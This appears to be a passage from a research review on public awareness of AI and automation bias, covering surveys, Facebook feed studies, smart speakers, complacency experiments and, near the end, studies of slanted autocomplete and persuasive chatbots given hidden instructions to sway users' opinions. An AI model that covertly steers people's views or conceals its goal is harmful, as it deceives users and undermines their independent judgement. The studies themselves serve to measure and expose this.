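Scores in Kennedy and colleagues' quiz differed most by education and income. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got every question right, compared with 14% of those with no more than a high-school diploma. The figures for upper-income and lower-income adults were 52% and 15%. Age mattered less. People aged 30 to 49 did about as well as those under 30 (38% and 35%), and only those aged 65 and over were far behind, at 18%. Men did better than women, 38% to 23%, but women were more likely to choose "not sure" on every question. Because the quiz had four options and no penalty for a wrong answer, some of this gap may reflect willingness to guess rather than knowledge.

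The gaps by education and income were smaller in Gallup's survey, and the widest gap was by age. Among graduates, 47% said they had used AI in the past week, compared with 31% of everyone else. The figures were 45% in households earning at least $120,000 and 30% in those earning less than $60,000. Among adults under 30 the figure was 46%, compared with 23% among those aged 65 and over. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found greater familiarity with AI among younger people, Londoners and people of higher socioeconomic status.

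Some of this reflects real differences in use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 22% of upper-income adults said they had a thermostat with AI, compared with 7% of lower-income adults, so a poorer person who says she has no such device is more likely to be right than a richer one. That explanation doesn't apply to systems that other people choose, such as the eligibility system a welfare claimant has to go through.

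The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, although Pew dropped a short explanation of AI from the question in 2026. The share who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% to 36% over the same period. The trend was uneven, with the share who said they did so less than several times a week rising from 44% to 50% in early 2024 before falling to 34%.

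This is weak evidence that people have become better at noticing embedded systems. Chatbots spread over the same years, and a person who started using one in 2025 would report more contact with AI while knowing no more about her thermostat. If the publicity leads people to take "AI" to mean a chatbot, they may even become less inclined to apply the word to a spam filter. Repeating the 2022 quiz with the same questions would be a better test than asking people how much they have heard.

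### A question that avoids the word AI

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, avoided the problem of definition by asking questions that people could answer without knowing what an algorithm was. To find out whether Facebook users realised that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts to show them, they asked 40 users to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story with all her friends, and asked whether it would appear in their own news feed. They also asked why people thought they missed stories.

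Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too seldom. The percentage is a rough estimate, because even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. Eslami and colleagues recruited people around Champaign, Illinois, to roughly match the US population in age, sex, race and socioeconomic status. The finding also describes Facebook users more than a decade ago.

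Awareness of Facebook's filter had no noticeable connection with years on Facebook, number of friends or the share of friends' posts that the algorithm let through. It was connected with more active use. Participants who knew about the filter visited Facebook 27 times a day on average, while the others visited seven times. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, which ordinary users couldn't see. All six who had never adjusted their feed settings were unaware of the filter, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because knowing about it could be a reason to adjust the settings. Still, the results count against the idea that people will discover a system just by using it for long enough.

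Most of those who knew had worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more posts from some friends than from others, and seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything that hundreds of friends posted. Only three had learned of it from outside sources such as news articles or other people. Both inferences depend on having something to compare or count, and a thermostat's owner has nothing like that unless she knows somebody with the same model.

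Eslami and colleagues then showed each participant the posts that Facebook had left out. Some had assumed that a friend had stopped posting or didn't want to share things with them, when the algorithm had hidden the friend's posts. The man who blamed his daughter for the thermostat's new setting also mistook a machine's action for a person's. Experiments on AI writing and search tools have since tested more directly whether people notice when a system influences their beliefs.

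Participants were often surprised or angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session. When they could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% of them between "shown" and "hidden". Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email, and 25 of them reported using Facebook differently. Many had begun sorting posts by date or had become more careful about what they "liked", and one had quit Facebook. These results are self-reported, come only from people who chose to reply, and have no comparison group. Participants had also spent up to three hours looking at their own feeds with a researcher, so they had done much more than learn that a filter exists.

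Larger surveys have since asked people to rate their own understanding. In 2018, the Pew Research Center reported that 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why their feed included some posts and not others. *To be or not to be algorithm aware* (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) found that about six in ten Norwegians reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Neither result can be compared with Eslami's 62.5% to show a trend. A person can know that Facebook filters her feed without understanding how, and a Norwegian who doesn't recognise the word "algorithm" may still have noticed that she never sees her cousin's posts.

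### Speakers that everyone can see

People who talk to a smart speaker know it is there, so speakers are useful for studying what people miss even when they know about a device. A speaker listens continuously for a wake word such as "Alexa", then sends the command that follows to the company's servers. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) had 17 owners and other users keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it.

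Most people in both groups were unsure whether the speakers were always recording. Many users reasoned that the speakers couldn't be, because storing and searching so much audio would cost too much. One user had bought a speaker on impulse and never connected it with privacy until the interview.

Most users knew about the privacy controls, but few used them to protect their privacy. Eleven of the 17 knew about the button that turns off the microphones, but only two had used it, and one of those mainly wanted to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Two people found the button during the interview and guessed that it turned off the sound. Others didn't trust it, including one who would rather unplug the speaker "because I understand how electricity works". Fifteen of the 17 knew that they could look through their past recordings. Eleven had done so, to see what they had said or whether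 anything funny had happened, but only one had deleted any. Leaving the controls alone may sometimes have been a reasonable choice, since most users valued the convenience and had few worries. A survey that asked only whether people knew about the controls would have made the group look well informed, without showing how rarely they used the controls for privacy.

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) followed this up by surveying 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. A browser extension randomly selected up to five of each owner's stored recordings and played them during the survey, so people were answering about things they had actually said at home. Almost half had not known that the company kept their recordings permanently, which was the default at the time. Owners considered permanent storage unacceptable for more than half of the recordings.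 Many people therefore had a clear preference about a setting but had never acted on it, in some cases because they did not know what the setting was.

The sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with technology. Malkin and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and people nervous about privacy might have refused to install the extension. The general public probably knew no more about stored recordings than this group did.

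The recordings also contained people who had not agreed to be recorded. Owners identified someone else in the household as the main speaker in 32% of them, and a guest in another 4%. Surveys tend to miss these people. Malkin and colleagues questioned only those who could control the device, and Pew asked its doorbell questions only of people who had one, which left out neighbours who walk past. In *Owning and Sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed people about speakers in shared homes, including the position of visitors, and recommended ways to avoid tensions over the devices.

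The limited evidence suggests that people who didn't set up a device know less about it. In Lau and colleagues' study, two of the three users who had never heard of the microphone button lived with a speaker that someone else had set up. One of these two also didn't know about the stored recordings. Another participant knew about the recordings and enjoyed finding out from them what the house-sitters had asked for. The house-sitters knew the speaker was there, but Lau and colleagues did not interview them, so we don't know whether they realised that their host could listen to the recordings later.

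## Laboratory studies of people who monitor or rely on automation

In most laboratory experiments, participants know from the start that the system is there, whereas surveys can find people who don't. When these participants miss one of the system's failures, the cause must be something other than not knowing that it exists.

### The engine monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, designed the experiment that many later researchers copied. Forty people took part across two experiments, each completing four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked the engine gauges and corrected faulty readings. Bagheri and Jamieson later used the same tasks. When the system failed to correct a faulty reading,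 the participant had to notice it and press a key.

The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. One group's monitor always corrected 14 of them and another's always corrected nine. The remaining participants' monitor switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor varied in performance caught 82% of its failures, while people whose monitor performed constantly caught 33%. The lower figure averages two constant groups. In one of them, the monitor missed a fault about every minute and a half, which might be expected to keep people alert. Perhaps each change in the monitor's performance drew people's attention back to the gauges, or perhaps people got into the habit of checking during the bad spells and kept it up during the good ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

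In the second experiment, Parasuraman and his colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, so participants had only the gauges to watch. Participants caught nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether the automated monitor's reliability was constant or varied.

People whose only job was to watch the gauges had the same kind of monitor and equally long sessions. If automation made people idle, or if two hours at a screen wore them out, this group should have missed failures too, but only the people who also had to steer did. This is the main reason to think the misses came from moving attention to other work and not from laziness. The steering needed a correction every few seconds, while people who glanced at the gauges usually saw nothing wrong. They therefore looked where looking had an obvious result, and some of their neglect of the gauges may have been rational.

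The inference has a gap, though, because someone with only one thing on the screen will probably look at it, lazy or not. The comparison shows that monitoring suffers only when other work competes for attention, but trust may still determine which task people neglect. Bailey and Scerbo found in 2007 that people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less well.

In an earlier study, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some of them with a computer aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People who had the aid were slower to respond to the first failure, but there was no reliable sign that they had become complacent. The lack of a competing task helps to explain this result. The evidence is also weak, because each person experienced only two failures.

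### Rarer failures, a central display and a simulated motorway

Even the better of the constant monitors in 1993 failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than an airline would accept. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) cut this to one failure in a half-hour session. Only about half the participants who were also steering and managing fuel noticed it, and fewer noticed it when it came late in the session than when it came early. A single failure is much closer to what the owner of a good product experiences, but it gives each participant only one chance to notice, so such an experiment needs many more people to produce a precise figure.

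People may also have missed failures because the gauges were at the side of the screen, while the steering task was in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre. People whose automated monitor had constant reliability still missed many of its failures, while those whose monitor varied in reliability still did well. The study had only 12 participants, six for each kind of monitor, but the results matched the earlier pattern. If this pattern holds generally, moving a thermostat's display from the hall to the living room would not much help an owner who is busy cooking dinner.

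The effect of reliability is less settled. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the engine-monitor experiment in 2004 and linked poor detection mainly to reliability that was both constant and high. People therefore seem to monitor a less reliable aid more closely, but not as closely as they monitor the task when they have no aid.

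De Waard and colleagues (1999) put 20 people in a driving simulator in which the car steered and kept its distance automatically. When the system failed to respond to another vehicle in front, only about half the drivers took over, even though the hazard was in the middle of the windscreen and the danger was easy to understand. However, the drivers knew that nobody could be hurt.

### Disengagement and drowsiness

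When a person monitoring automation misses a failure, the miss alone doesn't show what kind of lapse in attention caused it. The person may be growing sleepy, or may be wide awake but thinking about something else because nothing has happened for a while. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes to try to tell these lapses apart.

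Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Its altitude, speed, heading and flap readings drifted slightly all the time, and occasionally one changed by a larger amount for three seconds. Volunteers pressed one key if this change went in the same direction as the previous one and another key if it didn't. The wait between these larger changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Ficarella and colleagues used the length of the wait to produce disengagement, and the time since the start of the session to produce a loss of vigilance.

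Before a change that followed a long wait, people moved their eyes less often and rested them longer on each spot. As the session went on, by contrast, they rested their eyes on each spot for less time. They also blinked more often and for longer, and their eyelids drooped slightly, though the eyelid result became uncertain when the analysis allowed the trend to differ from person to person.

Only the length of the wait clearly affected how fast people responded. They took roughly a quarter of a second longer after the longest wait than after the shortest, but they did not slow down over the 90 minutes. So people monitoring a system can show signs of tiredness and still respond promptly, at least when the session includes a break, as this one did. The wait is also the part of the experiment that resembles using embedded products, although their owners wait for months.

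People judged 90% of the changes correctly, and long waits did not reduce this. But Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which somebody gave no answer, about one in ten, which complacency researchers would count as misses. The volunteers also had no other task, and people with a single task did well in 1993 too. The eye measurements predicted whether a response would be fast or slow with at most 56% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, which is too weak for an alarm meant to wake an inattentive pilot.

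### Taking an aid's word

An engine monitor corrects faults by itself, but many other systems tell a person what to do, so the person can follow bad advice as well as miss a failure. In the simulator experiment with 80 students, Skitka made the aid fail on 12 of 100 events. Six times it gave no prompt when a gauge or the map required a response, and six times it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

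| Type of event | Number | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The students without an aid received no directives, wrong or right. The last figure for wrong directives follows from their total score.)

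Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

Skitka published the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The bottom row of the table complicates that conclusion. Students with the aid did better overall because it helped them more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt them on the other 12.

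On ordinary events, the aid raised the share handled correctly from 82% to 94%, a gain of about 13 points before rounding. On events where the aid failed, it lowered the share from 99% to 47%, a loss of about 52 points. If those rates stayed the same, the gains and losses would balance when the aid failed on about one event in five, or at 80% reliability. Wickens and Dixon pooled results from many experiments and estimated a similar threshold, with an aid becoming worse than none at a reliability of about 70 to 75%. Both calculations treat every error as equally serious. If missing an event the aid fails to announce can crash the aircraft, while mishandling an ordinary one wastes a few litres of fuel, an aid could fail far less often than that and still do more harm than good.

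The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest how the errors came about. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it went wrong more often made fewer. Their scepticism may have protected them, or they may have caught more of the aid's mistakes because they kept checking the gauges. Students with and without the aid found the task equally difficult, and those with it steered no better, so they had not obviously put the attention they saved to good use.

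A second person did not help much in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Participants missed an average of 1.85 out of six unannounced events, with no reliable difference between pairs and individuals. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems. That is realistic for a busy colleague, but the result may not apply to a second person with no other work.

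### Experiments with AI advice

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Eleven were in healthcare, and others dealt with finance, national security, public administration and hiring. The usual measure was how often people agreed with incorrect AI recommendations.

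Incorrect automated advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Bond and colleagues (2018) gave 30 physicians automated readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Half of the readings were wrong. Wrong readings lowered accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others.

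Experience helped in both studies, but even experienced doctors were wrong more than half the time when the computer was wrong. The mammogram drop compares cases where the computer's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, so its size reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. A radiologist working alone might have scored somewhere in between.

People in these studies also missed some kinds of error more often than others. Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that users had more trouble spotting a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. Skitka's students showed the opposite pattern, following wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events. One difference is that a false alarm on an image marks a particular place that the user can inspect, while a wrong directive in the simulator called for a quick button press in the middle of other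 work. In household products, silent errors are likely to matter more, because a user whose email filter hides a landlord's message sees nothing to inspect.

The review also includes Duan and colleagues (2024), who reported that people tend to carry their trust in one AI system over to the next, which they don't generally do with human teammates. A year of good film recommendations might therefore make someone less inclined to question a new thermostat, even though the two share no software. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew very little tended to avoid it, and those who knew a lot best balanced reliance and caution.

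Some studies found no general bias towards the machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to decide whether to end teachers' contracts, and gave them an algorithm's score for each teacher. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name rather than a Dutch one. They relied on the algorithm selectively, when it agreed with a stereotype. Selten and colleagues (2023) and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) also found that people favoured advice that confirmed what they already thought. People who follow a wrong suggestion because it confirms their beliefs need a different remedy from people who are too busy to check it.

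Romeo and Conti looked only for studies of automation bias or over-reliance, and they left out conference papers, where much computer science research appears. The balance of positive and negative results in their review is therefore not a fair estimate of how common the bias is. In the mammogram and electrocardiogram experiments, the researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong, so the results describe what people do when an aid makes a mistake. How often an AI product misleads its users depends just as much on how often the product is wrong, and the best systems now make far fewer mistakes on many tasks than those of 2018 did.

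A later experiment shows that results can depend heavily on which participants researchers keep. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses as quickly as they could. In some sessions, a simulated aid, drawn as a cartoon figure, suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been correct. The more accurate aid did not make them reliably faster. They were slower with the less accurate aid than with none, and wrong suggestions slowed their correct answers by 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

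Zhang and colleagues removed four students, a ninth of the sample, who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the better aid was wrong. They judged that these students weren't properly engaged in the task. That may well be true, but automation bias in this experiment would also look like going along with a good aid on hard cases.

### One problem or two?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that the engine-monitor and advice experiments involved overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. A person who stops looking at the gauges will miss an unannounced fault and will also fail to see that a directive is wrong. Some people look at the gauges and still follow the wrong directive, and Parasuraman and Manzey thought they did so because they had not fully taken in what they saw.

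Their model also explains how the habit of skipping checks grows. When someone skips a check, usually nothing bad happens, because the automation is usually right. The person learns that the check was unnecessary and skips the next one more readily. How fast the habit grows depends on the person, the workload and how consistently the system performs. Practice alone doesn't prevent it, since practice with a reliable system mostly gives people more chances to skip a check without harm.

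In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that air traffic controllers were worse at detecting a conflict between aircraft when their automated aid had missed it than when they worked without an aid. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a strong claim, because most of the experiments available in 2010 had tried only brief instructions.

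### Is complacency a scientific idea?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that calling a lapse complacency replaces one label with another, when a scientist should break a large idea down into things that can be measured. They also argued that the idea cannot be shown to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

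Dekker and Hollnagel worried about circular explanations. For example, an accident investigator might say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, and then cite the missed warning as evidence of the complacency. No evidence could count against this explanation, and it doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to give less weight to states of mind that they can only infer, and to study the characteristics of people's performance instead.

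Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, citing a large body of experiments to defend the related concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each of these through behaviour, bodily signals or questionnaires, and can use them to make predictions that could be proved wrong. Complacency was not one of these concepts. Evidence that trust can be measured helps the case for complacency, but researchers still have to show that a trusting person checked less often than they should have.

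Dekker continued the argument in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), a reply to a suggestion that researchers could define terms such as complacency operationally, as whatever their tests measure. He objected that mathematics needs only to be consistent with itself, while a concept in psychology has to correspond to something in the world. He also called Parasuraman and Manzey's model circular, because it links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness, and each can be used as evidence for another. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extended the criticism to the field's habit of treating people as components of a work system, an analogy with machines that they traced back at least to Newton.

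The 1993 experiment is less open to the charge of circularity than most accident reports. It tested the prediction that people with other work to do would miss failures, and it included people with no other work, who could easily have missed them too. But the word "complacency" added very little to the result. Without it, the paper would still report that people caught 33% of failures in one condition and 82% in another, which is roughly the kind of research Dekker and Hollnagel were asking for.

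Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, although these don't address every cause of error. A radiologist might notice a faint spot on a scan, see that the computer has not marked it, and decide that it is probably harmless. Telling her to be more vigilant would not address her error, because she looked carefully but misinterpreted the missing mark.

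### From two hours to ten years

The experiments differ from everyday use of embedded products in ways that could bias their results in different directions. Failures are far more common in the laboratory. In the 1993 experiment, the more reliable of the two automated monitors with constant reliability failed 24 times in two hours. A thermostat that made one mistake a month would take two years to make 24. People catch a smaller share of failures when automation is more reliable, so they probably catch a smaller share in everyday use than the laboratory figures suggest.

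People can become much less watchful as a system improves and still miss far fewer failures, so they do not necessarily come to more harm. With the better monitor, a person who caught 33% of the failures would miss about 1.3 every ten minutes. If that monitor failed a tenth as often and the person caught only 5%, they would miss about 0.2. The exceptions are systems whose rare failures are much more damaging and systems that have left their users unable to cope when a failure comes.

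The sessions were also short, and researchers disagree about the effects of longer use. Parasuraman and his colleagues found that detection got worse after about 20 minutes, but Bagheri and Jamieson's participants moved closer to the best rate of checking in the later blocks. Both studies lasted about two hours, so they cannot show whether a household would settle into a sensible routine after a month or stop checking altogether.

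The most important difference between these studies and home use may be that participants were told to watch the automation. Many of them still missed a large share of the failures once they had other work, as people at home nearly always do. But it would be wrong to apply the 33% to someone whose utility enrolled her thermostat without her noticing. To study someone in her position, an experimenter has to build the automation into another task without mentioning it.

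## Experiments on AI suggestions that change opinions unnoticed

Autocomplete lets researchers build automation into another task. Email programs and word processors already finish people's sentences, so an experimenter can slant the suggestions without it looking odd. Participants can see the suggestions, so they have awareness of presence. But the experimenters don't tell most of them that the suggestions favour one side, or ask them to watch for it.

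### An autocomplete with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. A third of them wrote without help. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. When they paused, the assistant's suggestion appeared in grey at the cursor, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. A hidden instruction made the model favour social media in one group and criticise it in the other.

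Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Writers' answers to a later survey also shifted, which a wish to finish the paid task quickly would not easily explain. In that survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but the whole task took only about six minutes.

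Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, extended this research with five colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment. Their March 2026 paper in *Science Advances* reported two preregistered experiments (with plans filed in advance) involving 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) described the experiments for the news site PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

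In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, and another used autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which offered suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing. A third read a static list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. The survey afterwards included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone.

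The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain their influence. This doesn't prove that writing made the difference, because participants may have read more of the suggestions when they appeared at the cursor, just as they were wondering what to say next, than in a list they could skim.

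About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Because these people chose to refuse the suggestions, they may already have differed from the control group. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the refusers probably started further from the model's position than the average person, so comparing them with the control group understates how far they moved.

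The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote, so it could track how each person changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and received a completion arguing that the death penalty is unconstitutional. People with the assistant shifted towards the positions its suggestions favoured, while the control group did not.

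### Missing the slant

Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In 2023, people who already agreed with the model were less likely to notice its slant. Only 10% of them said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

However, the question combines two judgments, whether the suggestions were reasonable and whether they were balanced. Someone might notice that every suggestion opposed the death penalty but still agree that they were "reasonable and balanced" because the arguments seemed sensible. The three-quarters figure therefore probably overstates how many people missed the slant. Asking people which side the suggestions had favoured would be clearer.

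Participants also had little evidence for judging whether the suggestions were slanted. When Jakesch and colleagues had judges rate a sample of them, 86% of the suggestions that were complete sentences supported the intended side, but only 62% of those that finished a sentence the writer had begun. A person who saw a handful of suggestions had nothing to compare them with, whereas the Facebook users who discovered the news feed's filter could at least see that some friends appeared much more often than others.

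### Missing one's own shift

Most participants in the 2026 experiments disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. In the 2023 experiment, 34% of participants who shared the model's opinion said the model had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't.

Many of the people who denied being influenced may have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved by one point and the other half didn't move. In 2023, the share of people who said social media was good rose by only ten percentage points, less than the share who acknowledged some influence. Group averages can show that the assistant changed opinions, but not which of the people who denied being influenced were mistaken.

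Participants' memories give better evidence that some of them missed the change. At the end of the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought before they started writing. The groups were randomly assigned, so their answers should have been similar, but using the assistant shifted these recollections by 0.14 standard deviations. Bem and McConnell's essay writers had also remembered their old opinions as matching their new ones. People who misremember their earlier opinions in this way don't notice that they have changed their minds. The effect is small, but it makes the comparison between people who agreed and disagreed with the model less exact, because that comparison relies on the same recollections.

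### What writers saw in the replays

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) studied what happens while people write. They had 19 people do the social media task with a slanted assistant and then watch a replay of their session. The interviewer paused the replay at moments such as when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking. The team also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

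The interviews suggest a three-step process. A suggestion interrupts the writer's own thinking, the writer decides whether they agree with it, and then they adapt it to their own voice or add an example from their life. One participant said of the interruption, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". That participant's essay covered fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which they had planned to discuss.

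A writer who accepts only statements she believes can still produce a one-sided essay if the assistant offers her only one side, because most public questions have true points on both sides. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. One said they had not been influenced, because they had turned down some of the suggestions.

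Two participants said they read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then accepted later ones more readily. One began pressing tab before reading the whole sentence. This is very similar to the habit of skipping checks that Parasuraman and Manzey described, and it developed within a few minutes.

The logs show that the suggestions took up writers' attention. People with the assistant got about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic would appear in the essay, and raised by 65% the odds that the person would write about it in their own words.

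Some of this association probably arises because the model continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone already writing about loneliness will get more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

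It is less clear why a change in someone's writing should change their opinion. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey. The experiments were not designed to test which explanation is right. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits the last one best, because their essays contained none of the suggested text. Some of Bhat and colleagues' participants argued against suggestions they disliked, so a rejected suggestion could still affect what someone wrote about. But arguing back would not obviously bring anyone closer to the opinion the suggestions supported.

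### Told about the slant, and shifted anyway

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions ("nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

This result shows that knowing about a slant doesn't necessarily enable a person to resist it. Someone who learns that the suggestions were biased doesn't know how much they changed her opinion, so she can't easily correct for them. She may also have decided that the arguments were good. If she had never considered whether the death penalty is constitutional, a suggestion about it could give her a legitimate reason to change her mind, even though the assistant withheld the opposing arguments.

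The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warning, because its 1,097 participants were spread over four topics and several conditions. The wording of a warning may also matter. Science News compared the one in this experiment to ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes. Users can't tell from that notice which side of an issue the mistakes favor.

Research on chatbots suggests that a more specific warning can help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. With no disclosure, the chatbot moved people's support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Support moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw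 the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

Even these well-informed people's opinions shifted half as much as the others'. A chatbot is also easier to treat as an opponent than grey text in the middle of one's own sentence. This disclosure may therefore have worked better because it was more detailed or because the product was a chatbot. An experiment that showed autocomplete users the hidden instruction would help to distinguish these explanations.

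Specific warnings do not always work with chatbots either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports shopping experiments with 2,012 people. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products "Sponsored". When they later explained the whole experiment, the sales rate in this group fell by five percentage points, almost exactly as much as in groups that had received no warning. The explanation apparently gave people information that the warning and labels had not.

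### Writers who preferred the altered text

People may also notice what an AI does to their writing and keep it because they like the result. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. One of three ordinary AI models then wrote another version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or finished paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

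A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On 100-point scales, AI assistance made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated and had higher incomes. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme.

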